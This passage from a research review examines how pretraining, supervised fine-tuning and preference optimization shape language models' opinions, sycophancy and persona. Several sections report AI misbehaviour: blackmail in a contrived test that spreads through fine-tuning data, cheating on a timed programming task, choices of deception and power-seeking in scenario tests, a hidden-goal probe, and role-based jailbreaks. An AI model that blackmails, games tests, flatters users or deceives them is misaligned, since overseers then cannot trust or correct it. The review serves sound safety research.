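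To measure this, the researchers used a psychologists' word list that covers agency, or achieving one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, or relationships ("friends", "love"). They asked 27 positive versions of the question and 27 negative ones, such as what the worst thing ever is. On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On the negative versions, both differences reversed, so the models were responding to the question and not just favouring certain words.

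The contrast between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models is relative, since both rank love and friendship near the top. The Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models. Results on a list of moral words were less clear. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and purity words higher, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. These differences may therefore reflect each family's familiarity with the words more than its values.

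Christian and colleagues traced the agency and communion difference back by comparing the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma gave to the same words. The same split appeared in the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. They also used the training formula to work out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. If a new model's probabilities equal the old ones times exp(reward / β), then the logarithm of the ratio between any two models' probabilities works like a reward that would turn one into the other. They weighted this logarithm so that very improbable tokens wouldn't dominate. For the "greatest thing" question, the resulting reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes, and the gap tended to grow with size.

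They also trained their own reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using identical data and settings. In a run on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the final gap, and overcoming it seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

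There were two exceptions. Reward models built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from both other families after training on 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their method was designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities. The experiments may also overstate how durable the difference is, because Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which makes it easier for earlier preferences to persist, and because one-word answers give a reward model little to score except the word itself.

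Even so, the finding suggests that shared preference data need not produce a shared character. The KL penalty keeps each assistant close to its own starting model, and a reward model built from the same family tends to have similar preferences. Two developers could therefore train on identical data and still end up with assistants that differ in much the same direction as their base models did.

### Political preferences in reward models

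Reward models also seem to be politically biased. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of short statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The gap was largest for the largest model, but the three models also differed in their training data, so size may not be the cause.

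To test whether annotators' politics could explain the left-leaning scores, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on pairs of true and false statements, with no human preference data. They used four datasets (common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, school science, and simple facts written by language models) and three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

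The researchers then checked whether the truthfulness data contained political content. They ran a keyword search, read the matches, and found political content in about 2% of the dataset on misconceptions and under 1% of the others. The science questions, for example, included 35 items on climate change. A second search by language model also found very little. Before training, the researchers removed what the keyword search had found, so explicit political content is unlikely to have caused the lean. They also tested whether writing style could explain it, since false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more words like "not". A simple model given only runs of up to three words reproduced the lean on just one of the four datasets, the one written by language models.

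The lean varies a good deal by topic. The paper reports an overall effect and a separate adjustment for each topic, and the two have to be added together to get the lean on that topic. Negative numbers mean a higher reward for the left-leaning statement:

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
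| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

(The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.)

Fulay and colleagues don't identify the source of the left lean. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that it may already have been in Pythia. A reward model trained to score true statements higher has to draw on what its starting model treats as true, so if the pretraining text more often presents left-leaning claims as plain fact, the reward model would inherit the lean. Comparing the base models' probabilities for the paired statements would test this. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 wrote the left-leaning statements in a more factual tone, which Fulay and colleagues say they can't entirely rule out.

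Comparisons with real survey answers show a less clear pattern. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted the scores of seven reward models into distributions of answers to Pew's questions and compared them with the answers of 60 groups. The models differed greatly in how well they matched people in general, but the order of the groups from closest to furthest was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South with less education, and relatively far from people at the political extremes, which is hard to reconcile with a simple liberal lean. However, this kind of similarity measure gives higher scores to groups whose answers are evenly split, as it did for base models, so the order may be a poor guide to which opinions earn the highest reward.

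A left-leaning reward model doesn't necessarily produce a left-leaning assistant. Training can only select among answers the starting model gives, so the reward model's lean has no effect on a question where those answers all take the same political position. This may partly explain why preference optimization changed so little in the study by Bhatia and colleagues.

### Agreement with the user

Human judges may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer the human judge had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently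 among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

That made human feedback a plausible cause of sycophancy, but newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and more reasonable than that implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In three datasets, they scored how far each answer agreed with the user and separately judged whether the user's claim was valid.

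| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The gaps between the first and last columns are 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and are often largest where agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, these gaps don't control for other qualities of the answers, so they may partly reflect agreeable answers being better or worse in other ways.

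A weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the model. A reward model trained on many examples in which agreeing with the user was right may learn to favour agreement in general. Tests in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggest that preference models often exaggerate the biases in their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found sycophancy in a set of five high-quality reward models, along with biases related to length and overconfidence.

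Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models favour agreeing with a user over correcting a mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

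The formula predicts whether training will make a model more or less sycophantic. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers endorse a user's mistake, and each receives a reward β higher than the answers that correct it. Training raises the share to about 40%. If only 1% endorsed the mistake at first, the same reward difference raises the share to just 2.7%, so a model that rarely endorses the mistake before training still rarely does so afterwards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested the predicted direction by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

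A reward that encourages sycophancy can favour liberal answers for liberal users and conservative answers for conservative ones, so sycophancy can't easily explain why aligned models lean left on surveys in which the user has expressed no view. It could, however, make a model's opinions depend on who is asking, and a questionnaire that gives no information about the user wouldn't measure this.

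## Experiments that vary the training data and method

To find out what one part of the training does in practice, researchers have to train models themselves. A formula can show only where training should end up, and comparing released models shows only the combined effect of everything a developer did. In these experiments, researchers train several copies of the same base model, changing one thing, such as the example answers, and keeping the rest the same. If the copies differ by more than repeated runs of the same training would, the change caused the difference.

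Few research groups can afford to run these experiments on large models. Apart from some experiments on Gemini, nearly all the models in this section have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their training is shorter and simpler than a commercial assistant's.

### The same base model with different example answers

Bhatia and colleagues built a test of 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model writes five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over the topic's questions, and its drift is how much that average changes during a stage of training. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements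 and agreed with 92% of them.

Researchers trained two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3 on either WildChat or Alpaca, two public supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the share of Llama 3 3B's answers that were neutral by 0.38, within about the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

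The models picked up the stance of their training data, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so much of what the models learned was to decline to answer, as GPT-3.5 had.

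Alpaca's tendency to express support may not be political either. Supporting immigration is usually a liberal position and supporting the death penalty a conservative one, so a model that expresses support for whatever it is asked about shows a tendency to agree more than an ideology.

### How small the drift from ordinary preference data is

The researchers then continued training with preference optimization on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model and instead pushes the preferred answer's probability above the rejected answer's by a fixed margin. They describe the resulting drift as "minimal to no". The table gives their figures for UltraFeedback. Each cell shows the change in support, then in neutral answers, then in opposition:

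| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

"Minimal" fits PPO's effect on views about abortion, but it understates the shifts of 0.20 and 0.27 on climate action. SimPO's shifts on immigration and climate action are both larger than the 0.15 by which SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration. None of these shifts reaches the 0.38 from SFT on WildChat, so the results still support a weaker version of the claim that SFT usually matters more.

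The share of neutral responses also fell in all nine cases. UltraFeedback's ratings favor helpful responses, and refusing to discuss abortion isn't helpful, so preference fine-tuning may have undone some of the evasiveness that models learn from examples like WildChat's.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller drift to the preference pairs, whose two answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone and style.

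### When the two answers disagree

To test this explanation, the researchers made pairs of answers that do differ in stance. Qwen2.5 72B answered 9,453 prompts twice, once as a supporter of a position and once as an opponent. Asked how to handle violent criminals, for example, it called the death penalty "a just and necessary measure" in one answer and recommended rehabilitation in the other. The researchers trained some models with the supporting answers marked as better and others with the opposing answers marked that way.

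The table shows how much the favoured stance gained in Llama 3 3B, starting from the version trained on WildChat.

| Topic | PPO: support favoured / opposition favoured | DPO: support favoured / opposition favoured | SimPO: support favoured / opposition favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.43 / 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 / +0.08 | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.15 / +0.02 |
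| Climate action | +0.05 / +0.04 | +0.44 / +0.57 | +0.24 / +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 / +0.14 | +0.30 / +0.81 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

DPO can clearly change a model's opinions when the pairs disagree about them. (The paper's text labels the 0.46 for immigration as a change in support, but the full results show that it is the rise in opposition. Support fell by 0.06.)

The researchers say that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance it rarely took after SFT. Abortion is a counterexample, because opposition rose by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it must have started at 0.10 or below and ended at 0.90 or above.

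Their comparison of the three methods is less reliable. They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and SimPO's to its fixed margin. But they used a learning rate for DPO that was 20 times the one for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model, so the higher rate may partly explain why DPO changed the model's opinions more.

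PPO's effect also depended on the model it started from. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54, both larger increases than DPO produced. PPO learns only from answers the model produces, and a model that has learned to refuse may rarely produce an opposing answer for PPO to reward, whereas DPO trains on answers supplied in its dataset. The Alpaca results probably come from only one model, because the paper gives the same drift figures for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen, presumably due to a copying error.

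Bhatia and colleagues write that smaller values of β, the setting that controls how far DPO moves a model, hold it closer to its starting point. This seems backwards, because in the loss they print, as in the usual objective, a larger β means less change at the optimum. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) therefore reports the reciprocal of β as its measure of pressure from the preferences. Bhatia and colleagues say their own experiment confirmed their description. That could happen in a short run, because a larger β also makes the first updates larger, but the description wouldn't hold once training converged.

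### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Real training data rarely favors one side in every example. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how often the data favored each side. This is a different team from the one that trained "thinking" and "feeling" models. They took Pew survey questions on which the majority answer differed between American Democrats and Republicans, between college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, or between evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair of groups, they made 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

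The study trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here, an answer scored well if it matched an opinion drawn at random, with the odds set by the chosen proportion. Earlier stages used a balanced mixture of opinions, so that only the last stage favored one side.

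Two scores describe the result:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

amplification = agreement − group 1's share of the training data

Suppose 70% of the examples contain the Democratic answer, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 84 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 14 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement is 84/98, or 0.86, and its amplification is 0.86 − 0.70 = 0.16. If group 1's share is below 50%, the subtraction is reversed.

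The next table shows amplification averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor one-sided. A model that always gave the more common answer would average 25 points, one that reproduced the mixture would average 0, and one that ignored the data and split its answers evenly would average −25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training (reworded) | New questions |
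|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the lean of the data on every path, although one of the 45 results was negative. On new questions the scores were negative but far above −25, so the lean carried over more weakly. A model trained on Democratic answers to one set of questions gave more Democratic answers to others, as the persona account would predict.

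Some of the amplification comes from the scoring, because Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most probable answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question has reproduced the mixture perfectly, but its agreement is 1 because its most probable answer is always the Democratic one.

When the analysis was repeated with full probabilities, amplification was smaller but still positive, and it dropped most for SFT. The second score has a similar flaw because it measures how close the model is to the two groups' real answers. If Democrats split 80–20 on a question and Republicans 20–80, a model at 70–30 scores 0.83, even though it is less one-sided than Democrats are. So it isn't clear that SFT exaggerates anything.

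The evidence against DPO is stronger. Models trained on a balanced mixture had a confidence below 0.25 after SFT and about 0.7 after DPO, on a scale from 0 (an even split over the options) to 1 (certainty). DPO had made them favor one answer even when the data was evenly divided. This fits DPO's objective, which at the β used here would turn a 70–30 split in the preference pairs into near-certainty.

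When the models reasoned before answering, they largely stopped exaggerating the lean of their training data. The researchers added short chains of reasoning to the SFT and DPO examples, written by GPT-5.4 to lead up to each answer, and had the models write their own before choosing. Agreement then rose roughly in line with the training mixture. Since many current assistants reason before they answer, questionnaires answered without reasoning may overstate how one-sided those assistants are in use.

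(Before training, all three base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions. Liu and colleagues sensibly declined to treat that as an opinion.)

### Undoing a preference

Whether further training on balanced data corrects a model's political lean depends on the method. Liu and colleagues used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and then trained each version again. A second round of SFT brought every version to an even split when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. DPO on balanced data left each version close to where it had started.

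This follows from the two methods' objectives. SFT trains the model to match the proportions in the new data, regardless of its previous behavior. With DPO, two answers that each win half the time earn equal rewards, so training doesn't change the model's existing preference between them.

The same formula roughly estimates how much opposing data DPO needs. With this study's β of 0.1, undoing a preference of 99 to 1 takes a reward difference of 0.1 × ln 99, or about 0.46, which corresponds to pairs that favour the other side 61% of the time. Real runs stop before the optimum, so they may need more. The learning rate probably contributed too, since it was 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO.

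When DPO and GRPO both followed SFT, some versions did not reach an even split with any mixture. With DPO first, this happened to 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions. With GRPO first, it happened to 3 Llama versions, 7 Qwen versions and no OLMo versions. GRPO trains on differences between sampled answers, so it has almost no training signal when a model gives the same answer every time.

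A preference from earlier training can also affect a model after later training has reversed that preference. The researchers told models to disregard their instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, while those that had been Republican switched on only 2%. But when the researchers scaled down the weight changes from the second stage, the formerly Republican models switched on 59% of these questions and the formerly neutral ones on 13%.

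The second result is partly expected, because weakening the last training stage moves a model back towards its state before that stage. Still, two models with the same score on an opinion survey can respond very differently to the next prompt or the next round of training.

All of this training data consists of opinions by design, whereas less than 3% of the documents that Ceron and colleagues sampled from OLMo 3's SFT data leaned left or right. Liu and colleagues' experiments show what each method can do with opinionated data, and the amplification persisted when they mixed in general task data. Bhatia and colleagues' results are still a better guide to what ordinary data does.

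Training on different mixtures of opinion data did not consistently change scores on three tests of social bias, including BBQ and CrowS-Pairs. Political opinions and stereotypes therefore seem separate enough that a change in one is weak evidence of a change in the other.

### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning alone

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison in 2026 on much larger models. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only Gemini's SFT, and compared them with the released models, which had also been through the later stages. The tests covered:

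- choices in dilemmas about how an AI should behave, and how often the model recognized that it was in a test
- unsafe replies to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful
- cheating on a programming task, in which the model had to optimize a solution that a script timed
- various behaviours on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users

The two versions behaved very similarly throughout. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour. They warned against applying the result to other model families and said it may change in future versions of Gemini.

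None of these tests measured personality or political opinion. The result also doesn't show that preference training is unimportant for Gemini. Developers often use a finished model to write the SFT examples for the next one, and the finished model's behaviour may come from preference optimization or reinforcement learning. If so, SFT passes the effects of that earlier training on to the new model.

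### Traits that survive filtering

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that when SFT causes an unwanted trait, deleting the training examples that display it often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

One experiment trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on several sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts, which came from the SFT data of the open model Olmo 3. One set was the original answers, written by other companies' reasoning models, and another came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model doubted the date and blackmailed after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but largely did neither after training on the original ones, so these two traits came mostly from the model that wrote the answers.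 Changing the prompts reduced negative emotion, whichever model wrote the answers.

The next experiment shows why filtering fails. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the answers mentioned a date. The researchers treated these cases in three ways:

| Training data | Doubts about the date |
|---|---|
| Gemini's answers on the date prompts, Olmo's on the rest | Present |
| Olmo's answers on the date prompts, Gemini's on the rest | Absent |
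| Date prompts deleted, Gemini's answers on the rest | Still present |

The same happened with blackmail and with 540 role-play cases. Replacing the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Deletion leaves the model without an example of how to handle dates, so it apparently does whatever fits the rest of its training data, which still comes from Gemini.

This is close to what the persona account predicts. The researchers consider that explanation along with simpler ones, such as the filter missing milder examples of the trait. The three traits behaved differently, which the researchers count as evidence against a single "Gemini-ness". Blackmail was also easy to transmit. It increased when they used Gemini's answers for 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data.

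Liu and colleagues took versions of Llama that had been politically trained, had them answer ordinary test questions in maths, general knowledge and common sense, and then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the Llama models' political lean, even when they came from a different model family. A developer who uses another model's answers as SFT data may therefore pass on some of that model's opinions, even if none of the questions are political.

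### Changes made in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied only what the pretraining text said about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the others, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI behaves either well or badly in a difficult situation. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO.

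The test asks what an AI would do in thousands of scenarios, such as designing its own successor, and offers one acceptable and one unacceptable action. These are the rates of unacceptable choices in scenarios that the synthetic documents covered:

| Pretraining data | Base model | After SFT and DPO | Same, told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
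| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added at the end | 74% | 46% | 43% |

Most of the benefit of the good examples remained after post-training. The gap from the ordinary model shrank from 36 percentage points to 22, or to 25 with the instruction. The benefit also appeared in scenarios that the documents did not cover.

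The bad examples had a less predictable effect. A model that saw them throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the ordinary model, while one that saw them only at the end stayed worse. To explain the first result, Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train away from it.

The added documents hardly changed the base models' Big Five personality scores. They did change scores for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that effect.

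The pretraining effect on the scenarios may have lasted because post-training did little to address the same behaviour. The safety examples in the SFT and DPO data were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, while the scenarios were about deception and seeking power. The study also had no reinforcement learning stage and only one training run per model. The released OLMo 3 7B made the unacceptable choice 15% of the time without any added documents, so adding good examples to pretraining isn't the only way to get a low score.

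### Which stage matters for which data

SFT has the largest effect on opinions in most of these experiments, though they don't support a fixed ranking of the stages. It can have this effect even when nobody chose the data for its opinions. Preference optimization has a small to moderate effect when the paired answers take the same side and a very large one when they don't. Habits from pretraining persist most where later training provides no alternative.

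Which part of training has the most effect can also depend on the trait. In the OLMo 2 checkpoints that Yahia and colleagues tested, neither SFT nor the preference stage changed stereotypes much. The choice of base model affected cognitive biases more than swapping the SFT data did.

Sycophancy is the clearest case in which the preference stage had the larger effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The increase was smaller when the researchers used only preference pairs judged by a GPT model than when they used only pairs built by a simpler rule called delta learning.

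Neutral data was enough to transfer sycophancy, and maths answers were enough to transfer a political lean, so a developer can't assume that a trait will stay the same just because the preference data never mentions it. Knowing which models wrote the answers, as well as what the answers are about, helps to predict how a dataset will change a model's character.

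## Measurements of what changes inside the network

The training experiments compare what models write. Researchers who have a model's weights can also compare what its base and aligned versions compute from the same text before they answer. This could help distinguish the three accounts, because a model that has lost its knowledge of other characters might give the same questionnaire answers as one that still has that knowledge but no longer uses it.

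### Activations, directions and probes

A layer's activations for one token are a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, and a direction is another list of the same length. To score a text along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. For example, with lists of two numbers, activations of (3, 1) score 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8 along the direction (0.8, −0.6), and activations of (1, 3) score 1 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.0.

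A direction in the network's activations may represent anger if angry texts score high along it and calm texts score low. Researchers can find this direction by subtracting the average activations for calm texts from the average for angry texts. Yu and colleagues used this method for moral foundations. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a simple statistical model that learns from labelled texts which direction best separates the labels. Both methods pick up anything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the angry texts are also shorter, the direction will partly represent length.

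A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a few features without needing labels. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers work out what the feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. To test whether a direction affects what a model writes, they can steer the model by adding the direction to its activations.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues state the persona account in four parts:

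1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. This includes many possible versions of the Assistant, the character who answers the user in a dialogue.
2. Each post-training example works as evidence about that character. Versions of the Assistant that would have given the example answer become more probable, and the others less.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation so far affect which version appears.
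4. The Assistant's character largely determines how the system behaves, so the way to predict its behaviour is to ask what the Assistant would do.

The second part is Bayes' rule. Suppose a model initially treats three kinds of Assistant as possible, and a training example contains code with a security hole that the user didn't ask for. The numbers here are hypothetical:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing such code | Probability after |
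|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 60% | 2% | 8% |
| Sarcastic joker | 30% | 20% | 39% |
| Saboteur | 10% | 80% | 53% |

The saboteur is now the most probable character, which would explain why models trained on insecure code expressed a wish to harm humans. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might have written it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed. This fits the results of inoculation prompting, in which researchers added such a request to the training prompts and the wider change in behaviour did not appear.

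Other odd results also fit. A model trained to use archaic bird names claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-finished sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model gave making paperclips as the goal. That goal is familiar from stories about AI takeover, and Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have encouraged it.

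Evidence from inside networks suggests that the Assistant shares features with other characters. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active when the model withholds something it knows and in stories about people hiding their feelings. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its aligned version too. In one study cited by Marks and colleagues, under 1% of features were specific to the aligned model. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are.

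But the theory is hard to refute because it allows for new abilities, several versions of the Assistant and lapses out of character. Claude Haiku 4.5 once concluded in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct and then answered "No". Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a character and doing it badly. That may be right, but a theory this flexible needs to be tested on predictions made in advance, and most of the results above came before the theory.

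### What might lie behind the assistant

Marks and colleagues discuss several views of what else, besides the Assistant's character, might shape an AI assistant's behaviour. The views differ in what a test of the assistant persona would miss:

| View | What lies behind the assistant persona | What a test of that persona could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral simulator with no goals | Very little |
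| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona answers | A goal that none of the personas has |
| Actor | Another human-like persona playing the assistant | The actor's own aims, if they distort the performance |
| Narrative | A story in which the assistant is a character | Where the plot is going |
| Shoggoth (a fictional monster) | An alien agent that uses the assistant as a mask | The agent's real goals |

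The router selects which character the model plays. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, and an honesty questionnaire would not detect this.

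Existing evidence counts mainly against the extreme views. Outside the chat format, aligned Claude models mostly continue text as a base model would and show no sign of an agent pursuing its own plans. The coin-flip experiment, in which the assistant's preferences affected text written for the user, counts against the strictest operating-system view. Marks and colleagues think the persona account might become less accurate as developers do more post-training, though they saw no sign of this during 2025.

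### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, it should have a place among them in activation space. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the aligned models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. With Claude's help, they listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
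2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. A judge model discarded the answers that weren't in character. The average activations over the remaining answers became the role's persona vector.
4. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most.

The main direction ran from roles like bard and ghost to roles like reviewer and consultant. The order of the roles along it was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, lay almost at the consultant end of this direction but much closer to the middle of the other leading directions.

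Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis slightly differently, as the average for ordinary answers minus the average for fully played roles. Anyone could calculate such a difference for any model, but here it closely matches the main direction, so being like the Assistant is the largest difference between these characters. This result depends on which roles are on the list. Many are theatrical, so the main direction may partly separate plain prose from dramatic prose. A second analysis, which used 240 traits instead of the roles, makes this less of a worry. Its main direction ran from traits such as "calm" and "methodical" to ones such as "flippant" and "bitter".

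To find out whether post-training creates this structure, the researchers gave the base version of Gemma text that the aligned version had written, and found almost the same main directions. The base model can evidently distinguish these characters in text, but this doesn't show that it would produce them itself.

They also steered two base models along the axis taken from the aligned versions and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end made the models describe supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and religious callings less often. Their self-descriptions also became more agreeable. Gemma mentioned fewer neurotic traits as well, which matches the calmer, more agreeable profile that Han and colleagues found in aligned models. Llama, however, mentioned fewer traits related to openness, the trait on which aligned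 models most clearly scored higher. The axis therefore can't account for the whole questionnaire profile.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to the Assistant's region but keeps it there only weakly. The models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of jailbreak prompts that assigned a harmful role, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the same kinds of request without a role. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant's end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

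The models seem to respond mostly to what the user has just written, rather than sliding gradually as the researchers' term for this movement, "persona drift", suggests. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but predicted the change from the previous answer poorly. Limiting how far activations could move from the Assistant's end cut harmful answers to the role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability, so the axis affects behaviour. None of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning, and other AI models played the users.

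### Traits at the start of pretraining

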